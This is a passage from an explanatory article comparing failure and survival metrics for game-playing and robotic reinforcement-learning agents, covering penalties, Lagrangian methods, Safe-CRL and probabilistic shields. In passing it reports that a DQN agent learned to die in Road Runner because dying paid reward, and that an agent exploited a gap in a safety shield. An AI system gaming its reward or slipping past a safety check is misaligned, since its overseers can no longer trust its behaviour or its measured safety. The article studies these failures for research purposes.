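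With enemies on the level, DQN became what the researchers call cautious, defeating only 1.38 enemies per episode, compared with 3.28 to 3.78 for the other algorithms. Early deaths don't explain the difference, because even if DQN had defeated no enemies in its failed episodes, it would have averaged only 1.8 in the ones it won. The researchers think the 50-point penalty taught the network to avoid enemies in general. But DQN also had the lowest win rate, so avoiding enemies did not make it safer overall.

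The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN. The win rates come from the last 500 training episodes, when DQN chose a random action in 5% of steps and the others in only 1%. Over 190 steps, that is nine or ten random actions for DQN and about two for the others, and a single random action at the edge of a gap can be fatal. These extra random actions can't have lowered DQN's win rate much on the version with blocks, where it won 93.4% of episodes, but they may matter more when there are enemies.

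The results also depend on the order of the obstacles. When Ponnock and Ho divided the level into six segments and reversed their order, Monte Carlo's average win rate fell from 94.7% to 48.5%. Four of its ten training runs ended with win rates below 10%, so the other six must have averaged between 74% and 81%, and the overall average is not typical of either group. DQN won about 77% of episodes on the reversed level, so it failed less often there than Monte Carlo.

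### Dark Souls and the death rates of agents that never win

Win rates are uninformative when agents almost never win. In *DSLE*, Gezgin, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) present software for training agents on the 22 boss fights of Dark Souls: Remastered, an action game known for its difficulty. They trained PPO and DQN on five of these fights, using the screen image as input and about four decisions per second of play. The reward was 100 points for a win and −10 for a death, with much smaller amounts for damage dealt, damage taken and time.

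PPO won 5 of 1,971 fights against the Asylum Demon, the game's tutorial boss, and DQN won 8 of 2,469. Neither beat any of the other four bosses. A script that healed when its health was low, and otherwise alternated between walking forward and attacking, beat the tutorial boss in 63 of 100 fights.

The software has separate signals for fights that end in a win or a death and for those that reach the time limit. The published results give wins, survival times and damage, but no separate count of time-outs. It is still possible to estimate the death rates. Each algorithm trained for about 500,000 steps per boss, over five training runs, and a fight could last up to 7,200 steps. So at most 69 fights per boss can have reached the limit, and nearly all the others that the agent didn't win must have ended in its death. Dividing the fights without a win by the number of steps gives these approximate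 deaths per 1,000 decisions:

| Boss | PPO | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum Demon | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Capra Demon | 12.8 | 25.1 |
| Chaos Witch Quelaag | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| Ornstein and Smough | 10.6 | 16.4 |
| Gwyn, Lord of Cinder | 11.8 | 19.9 |

DQN died more often than PPO against every boss, and about twice as often against the Capra Demon, although both had a 0% win rate there. These deaths occurred during training, including DQN's early random exploration, so they don't show how the finished agents compare.

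The agents could also have a low death rate without playing well. Both algorithms had their lowest death rate against Quelaag, where the median fight lasted 52 to 68 seconds, depending on the method, but the agents did almost no damage. They lived longer because Quelaag approaches slowly, while the Capra Demon attacks at once in a cramped arena. Gezgin and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting survival time together with damage dealt.

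The agents did not learn to stay alive despite the penalty for dying. An agent that evaded the boss until the time limit would have lost only 7.2 points in time penalties, compared with 10 points for dying, but the average reward stayed near −10 throughout training.

The main reason is probably the short training. Each run had 100,000 decisions, compared with about 50 million in an Atari study that trains on 200 million frames. Even so, a run took 9 to 41 hours because the game runs at its normal speed. Gezgin and colleagues say their results show what the methods achieve with this much training, not how well they could eventually play.

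The failure rate also depends heavily on the character the agent controls. A policy trained by an evolutionary method won none of its 5,000 fights against the Capra Demon with the standard character, but a policy trained by the same method won 96% with a much stronger character.

The exhaustive testing used for Atari would not work in this game. When the researchers repeated the same sequence of actions ten times from the same saved game, the fights began to differ by the twelfth step. Thirty runs would therefore cover only a sample of the possible outcomes, and a shield that looked ahead could not rely on its predictions.

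### Survival and score across 200 games

The IPR-1 study allows a broader comparison because it measures survival and score separately on the same 200 games. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and DQN with different objectives and gave GPT-5 matching instructions. In the table, random play is 0 and human play is 1. Ranks are averages among 30 competitors, and lower is better.

| | Survival | Survival rank | Score | Score rank |
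|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained for score | 0.120 | 15.0 | 0.534 | 8.0 |
| PPO, trained to survive | 0.125 | 14.0 | 0.588 | 7.3 |
| DQN, trained for score | 0.125 | 13.7 | 0.445 | 10.8 |
| DQN, trained to survive | 0.121 | 14.4 | 0.497 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5, told to score | 0.108 | 15.2 | 0.371 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5, told to survive | 0.140 | 10.5 | 0.263 | 8.0 |
| IPR-1 | 0.252 | 2.6 | 0.493 | 8.5 |
| Random play | 0 | 16.2 | 0 | 12.3 |
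| Human | 1 | 5.7 | 1 | 2.9 |

PPO trained for score closes more than half the gap between random and human play in score, but only about an eighth of the gap in survival. Rescaled survival times tend to be low, but the ranks show the same pattern. PPO ranks well ahead of random play by score (8.0 against 12.3) but only slightly ahead by survival (15.0 against 16.2).

Rewarding survival made little difference. PPO's survival value rose from 0.120 to 0.125, and DQN's fell slightly, so the choice of reward can't fully explain why these agents die early. They may also die early because each algorithm had to learn one model for all 200 games and didn't become skilled enough at any one of them to avoid the dangers. GPT-5 needed no training on the games, and its survival rank improved from 15.2 to 10.5 when it was instructed to survive.

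IPR-1 has by far the best survival rank, but PPO ranks higher by score under both objectives. A further experiment, which used a different scale, compared versions of IPR-1 that share the same language model. The full system scored higher than the version trained with PPO (1.34 against 1.23) but survived for less time (0.76 against 1.00).

Zhang and colleagues also describe games, such as Road Runner, in which DQN learned to die because dying brought it reward. Agents that plan with a learned model of the game often stopped moving when they were unsure what to do. Their survival values were only about 0.10, so on average standing still didn't keep them alive for long.

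In the study's test on unseen games, the average survival time does not separate deaths from time-outs, because it includes both episodes that ended in an irreversible failure and episodes that reached the game's own time limit.

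## What failure metrics show about agents trained to avoid failure

Agents fail less often when their training takes failures into account, but some of them also stop getting anything done. Whether safety lowers performance depends on the task, the training method and what the evaluator counts as performance.

### Penalties, multipliers, controllers and shields

A fixed penalty for each failure leaves the designer guessing how large it should be. A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty that adjusts itself. The designer sets a limit d on the average cost per episode, and after each round of training the program updates the penalty λ:

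new λ = max(0, λ + k × (C − d))

C is the average cost in the latest round, and k sets the size of the adjustment. In the platform game with d = 0.1 and k = 10, the penalty for a death grows by 11 points per round while the agent dies 1.2 times per episode. Once the agent dies 0.05 times per episode, the penalty shrinks by half a point per round. PPO-Lagrangian, the algorithm from the Safety Gym comparison, adjusts its penalty this way.

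The multiplier tends to overshoot. It keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest just when the cost comes down to the limit. The agent then becomes more cautious than it needs to be, the penalty slowly falls, and the deaths return. A PID controller, the device that holds a car at a set speed in cruise control, can dampen these swings:

λ = max(0, a × (C − d) + b × (sum of C − d over all rounds) + c × (rise in C since the last round))

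The first term disappears as soon as the excess does. The middle term is essentially the ordinary multiplier, and the last term can raise the penalty before the cost reaches the limit.

*Seeing Before Colliding* argues that PPO-Lagrangian responds too late for racing, because its multiplier grows only after the cost has exceeded its limit, and a collision at racing speeds is instantaneous and irreversible. The paper therefore adds a warning signal from a vision-language model to the cost. The objection is strongest for crashes during training. A finished policy can brake in time even if its training recorded a cost only on impact, because the algorithm learns which earlier actions lead to later costs.

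Shields, like the one added to the Atari agents, replace individual actions, so they can prevent even the first death if they detect which actions are dangerous.

### Learning to survive without a penalty

Training can also use information about failures without setting a penalty or a limit. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to reach a given position and stay there. A failure ended the episode, as in a game with a single life. The robots learned only from their own recorded runs and whether each run had ended in failure.

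The starting point was an existing method, Scaling-CRL, which uses contrastive learning. It takes an action from a recorded run and a position that the robot reached later in that run. One network, the critic, learns to give this pair a high score and to give low scores to positions from other runs. The policy then learns to choose actions that score highly for the position it has to reach. The method picks the later position at random, h steps ahead with probability

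(1 − γ)γ^(h−1)

so that near positions come up more often than distant ones.

This procedure gives too much credit to runs that end badly. Suppose one robot arrives at the goal and falls over after 10 steps, while another stands there for 500. Whichever later position the method picks, in both runs it is the goal, so both get the same credit. The method ignores how much of the future the fall has removed. Li and colleagues call the part that remains the survival mass. For a single run with L steps left before the failure, it is

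Z = 1 − γ^L

With their γ of 0.99, it takes these values:

| Steps left before the failure | Survival mass Z | log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | −2.35 |
| 100 | 0.634 | −0.46 |
| 500 | 0.993 | −0.01 |

The true value of an action is the survival mass, Z, multiplied by the chance of being at the goal if the robot is still up. The critic's scores are logarithms, so the corrected method, Safe-CRL, adds log Z to them when it trains the policy. A small extra network estimates Z by learning to predict whether the robot will still be up after a random number of steps. Safe-CRL also gives runs with little survival mass less weight when it trains the critic.

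The correction has no weight to tune because Li and colleagues derive it from the definition of the goal-reaching value, in which a robot that has fallen receives no further reward. Since the robot never earns less than 0, it has no incentive to fall, unlike an agent that loses a point at every step of a game.

### Why the result needs three metrics

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. In two tasks, a simple robot or a car has to avoid obstacles, hazards and moving objects. In the other ten, a four-legged robot (Ant) or a humanoid fails if it falls, and in the four "Pitfall" tasks also if it enters a hazard area. They measured three things:

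- Time at goal is the average number of steps per episode that the robot spends in the goal area.
- Survival time is the average number of steps before a failure or the time limit.
- Goal coverage is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches the goal at least once, which makes it an ordinary success rate.

Each cell in the table shows Scaling-CRL first and Safe-CRL second.

| Task | Time at goal (steps) | Survival time (steps) | Goal coverage (%) |
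|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.94 → 1.98 | 555 → 632 | 81.6 → 83.0 |
| Car Goal | 2.17 → 2.39 | 465 → 550 | 74.2 → 79.7 |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87.2 → 81.0 |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58.3 → 54.0 |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56.1 → 46.0 |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62.4 → 51.8 |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 72.9 → 62.7 |
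| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 41.8 → 51.3 |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 60.9 → 78.5 |
| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 5.6 → 31.9 |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 53.7 → 68.0 |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 30.8 → 66.7 |

With Safe-CRL, average survival time and time at goal rose in all 12 tasks, but goal coverage, the share of episodes that reached the goal, fell in five, all of them with the four-legged robot. In one of these, Ant Goal, the robot trained with the older method often reached the goal but fell soon afterwards. The average stay in episodes that reached the goal, calculated by dividing time at goal by coverage, rose from about 317 steps with the older method to about 844 with Safe-CRL. Coverage alone would have made Safe-CRL look worse at this task.

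Survival time alone would be no better, since a robot that stood still without falling would get the full 1,000 steps. Time at goal depends on both reaching goals and staying at them, so it can rise even if the robot reaches fewer goals, as it did in those five tasks. Readers need all three figures to see that Safe-CRL reached fewer goals there but stayed at them much longer.

The drop in coverage is hard to explain from the published results. It is about 4 points in H-Maze, roughly as large as the variation between training runs, but about 10 points in Cross Maze and Big Maze, clearly larger than that variation. Li and colleagues observed robots slowing down or taking detours around hazards, so a more careful robot may fail to reach some distant goals within 1,000 steps. They also report that Safe-CRL doesn't fix the older method's uneven exploration, which leaves some goal positions poorly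 practised.

In Point Goal and Car Goal, a new goal appears as soon as the robot reaches the old one, so time at goal is roughly the number of goals reached. The number of goals reached per 1,000 steps of survival fell from 3.5 to 3.1 in Point Goal and from 4.7 to 4.3 in Car Goal. The safer robots reached goals slightly more slowly but made up for it by surviving longer.

Because of the time limit, survival times understate the improvement in the safest tasks. In Ant Goal, survival time only about doubled. If the chance of a fall were the same at every step, the two average survival times would correspond to about 2.1 and 0.19 falls per 1,000 steps, an elevenfold difference. This is only a rough estimate, since the risk probably varies from step to step.

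Li and colleagues also tested the two corrections separately, using smaller networks and three training runs. On Humanoid Goal, the older method averaged 13.8 steps at the goal and 113.9 steps of survival. Reweighting the critic's training raised these to 28.3 and 146.1, while adding log Z to the policy's score instead raised them to 288.7 and 397.0. Both changes together gave 297.0 and 413.4, so nearly all the gain came from including survival in the choice of actions. When they multiplied log Z by 5, going beyond the value that the theory gives, survival time generally rose further, but the effect on time at the goal varied between tasks.

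The size of these gains depends partly on the test conditions. Li and colleagues made the floor more slippery for the walking robots and weakened many of the humanoid's joints so that falls would be common. A method that corrects for falls would probably help less when the robots fall less often.

### A shield with a risk budget

Safe-CRL makes failures rarer but sets no limit on their probability. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) guarantees such a limit with a shield. The designer chooses the highest acceptable probability of reaching an unsafe state, such as 1%, and the shield keeps the agent within it during and after training. The shield requires the probability of each action leading to each next state, at least for the parts of the game that affect safety.

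The program first calculates β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve from state s. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. Otherwise it is

β(s) = the minimum over all actions of Σ P(next state) × β(next state)

A program can solve this by starting with β = 0 for all safe states and applying the formula repeatedly. The values approach the true ones from below, so stopping early makes the game look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a variant that gives an upper bound.

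The agent then carries a risk budget, which starts at the chosen limit. Whenever it acts, it also decides how much of the budget to assign to each state that might come next. Two rules apply:

- The assigned budgets, averaged over the possible next states, may not exceed the current budget.
- No state may get less than its own β, because no policy could stay within a smaller budget from there.

Suppose the agent has a budget of 5% and considers a jump. It would land on solid ground, where β is 1%, with probability 0.9, and on a crumbling ledge, where β is 20%, with probability 0.1. The jump needs a budget of at least 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%, so the shield allows it, which leaves 2.1% for later risks. With a budget of 2%, the agent could at most jump some of the time and take a safer action otherwise.

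The risk budget covers the whole episode, whereas the Atari shield looked only a few steps ahead. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a policy trained inside the shield meets the limit if its choices depend only on the current state and budget. They also prove that the best shielded policy comes as close as desired to the best policy that meets the limit, if the estimate of β is accurate enough and the limit leaves some slack.

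### Shielded PPO against constrained methods

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested PPO with the shield in six small environments. They compared it with ordinary PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update to keep the expected cost within its limit. They report the results as learning curves.

In both versions of Bridge Crossing, the agent has to get past lava on a 20 × 20 grid and earns 1 point for reaching the other side. On 4% of its moves, it goes in a random direction other than the one it chose, so the chance of slipping into a particular neighbouring square is 0.04/3, or about 1.3%. A single step next to a lava square therefore carries more risk than the 1% allowed for the whole episode.

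Ordinary PPO learned almost immediately to walk straight up, the best route if safety doesn't matter. The shielded agent had to find a longer route, over the bridge in one version and around the lava in the other, and took significantly longer to learn it, but it also ended up earning 1 point or nearly 1 point. A ranking by reward and speed of learning would put ordinary PPO first. Applying the 1% limit before ranking rules out ordinary PPO, because the straight route is too risky.

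In the other environments, the shielded agent learned only slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. It met the safety limit throughout training in all six environments and never needed more than 100,000 steps to learn. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also seemed to learn to respect the limit, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspect that these methods learn slowly when the limit is very strict.

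The comparison gives the shield a large advantage, because it receives the probabilities of every dangerous event in advance, while agents trained with the other methods have to discover the dangers by failing. The results are therefore strong evidence of what an agent can do with such knowledge, but weaker evidence that shielding is the better learning method.

The environments are also tiny by the standards of video games. The largest is a version of Pacman on a 15 × 19 grid with one ghost, where the agent collects coins and must avoid the ghost for up to 1,000 steps. If every arrangement of the remaining coins counts as a separate state, there are far too many states to calculate the danger in each. But coins can't kill the agent, so the researchers left them out of the calculation, which reduced the number of states to a little over 100,000. The same method could help in other games where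 most of what is on the screen is harmless, but only if the rules by which the enemies move are known.

### Learning the shield from data

In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) estimate these probabilities from recorded play. They look for a set of states in which the agent can remain, with probability at least 1 − ε, for a chosen number of steps. The shield then allows only actions that keep the agent in this set with that probability.

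For each action, the program estimates the probability of remaining in the set and subtracts a margin for uncertainty, which is larger where it has little data. If ε is 0.01, an action needs a probability of at least 0.99. An action with an estimate of 0.995 and a margin of 0.02 counts as 0.975, so the shield blocks it. If more data reduce the margin to 0.003, the action counts as 0.992 and the shield allows it. The shield therefore blocks more actions at first and can allow more as the agent gains experience.

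A program that searches many possible sets may find one that looks safe in its data only by chance. An evaluator who tests 20 agents and reports the best result has the same problem. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore use some recordings to find a candidate and new, independent ones to check it. If the candidate fails the check, the old shield stays in place.

Passing a check gives only a limited guarantee. In the simplest version, the guarantee covers one step at a time. With ε = 0.001, it allows up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the set at each step, so the guaranteed chance of staying in the set for 1,000 steps is only 37% (0.999^1,000), though the true chance may be much higher. Each check can also be wrong. At 95% confidence, a training run with 20 checks could be expected to accept up to one unsafe set by mistake.

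The method also assumes that the agent starts with a small safe set and that the probabilities are a weighted sum of known features of the state and action. The second assumption is hard to justify when the agent sees the game only as a screen image, because nobody knows in advance which features matter.

### When safety costs performance

In several of these tasks, safety and performance hardly conflict, because a failure ends an episode in which the agent could have earned more reward. This is true of most of Safe-CRL's tasks, and it may also be why the Crafter agent with a penalty for dying got better at the hardest achievements.

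In Bridge Crossing, the safe route leads to the same reward but takes longer to learn because it is harder to find. A researcher who stopped training early would have concluded that the limit lowers the reward. If the agent lost a point per step, the safe route would also lower its final score, because it is longer.

Some safety limits forbid what the agent needs to do to earn its reward. In another of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' environments, the agent keeps a streaming buffer filled with data and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. On average, 0.7 packets leave at each step, while the fast action adds 0.9 and the slow action adds 0.1. The agent would have to choose the fast action three-quarters of the time to keep the level steady, but the safety limit allows only a 0.1% chance of using it in more than half of the 40 steps. The shielded agent improved during training but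 still lost points. Better training can't remove this conflict, so the designer has to decide whether the limit is worth the lost points.

A low reward under a limit can therefore mean either that the limit rules out higher rewards or that the algorithm failed to find a good policy within it. In some environments, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned less than the shielded agent did under the same limit, so a higher reward was possible. PPO-Lagrangian's four-legged robot in Safety Gym earned essentially no reward, and its results alone don't show how much was possible under the limit. Constrained methods have had similar trouble in environments built on the commercial game Doom. Six popular methods, tested in six of these environments at three levels of difficulty, showed clear weaknesses in balancing the task against the safety limits.

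The answer also depends on the measure of performance. In Ant Big Pitfall, Safe-CRL lowered the success rate by 10 points but nearly quadrupled the time spent at the goal. The safer agent is therefore worse for tasks that only require reaching the goal once, such as deliveries, but much better for tasks that require staying there to work.

### Counting the failures during training

Measurements of the finished agent leave out how often it failed during training, which differs greatly between these methods. Penalties, multipliers and Safe-CRL all learn from failures, so the agent has to fail before they can have any effect. The finished humanoid in Humanoid Goal lasts 386 steps on average. At that rate, 100 million steps of training would take about 260,000 episodes. Because episodes are capped at 1,000 steps, an average of 386 means that at least 61% of them end in a fall. The humanoid falls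 even more often earlier in training.

A shield can avoid most of these failures if someone supplies a model of the danger or a safe set to start from. In Bridge Crossing, the shielded agent needed more steps to learn than ordinary PPO, but it kept to the 1% limit at every step. The extra steps are worthwhile when failures during training do real harm.

A shield that guarantees safety during training can still let the agent die. In Pacman, the guarantee limits the chance of death to 1% per episode, which allows an average of five deaths in every 500 episodes. Training lasted 500,000 steps, or at least 500 episodes. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also note that violations can occur before the shield exists, while the program is still estimating the danger. A fair count includes any failures in the data used to build the shield.

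Evaluating a shielded agent also requires counting the actions its shield blocks. In the DQN version of Hashimoto and colleagues' method, the agent learns from the action the shield carried out, not the one it proposed. The agent never sees what a blocked action would have led to, so it may keep proposing that action. The failure rate with the shield on measures the agent and the shield together. If the shield is removed after training, or has a gap like the one the Road Runner agent found at the top of the screen, the blocked actions are a better guide than that failure rate to what the agent will do.
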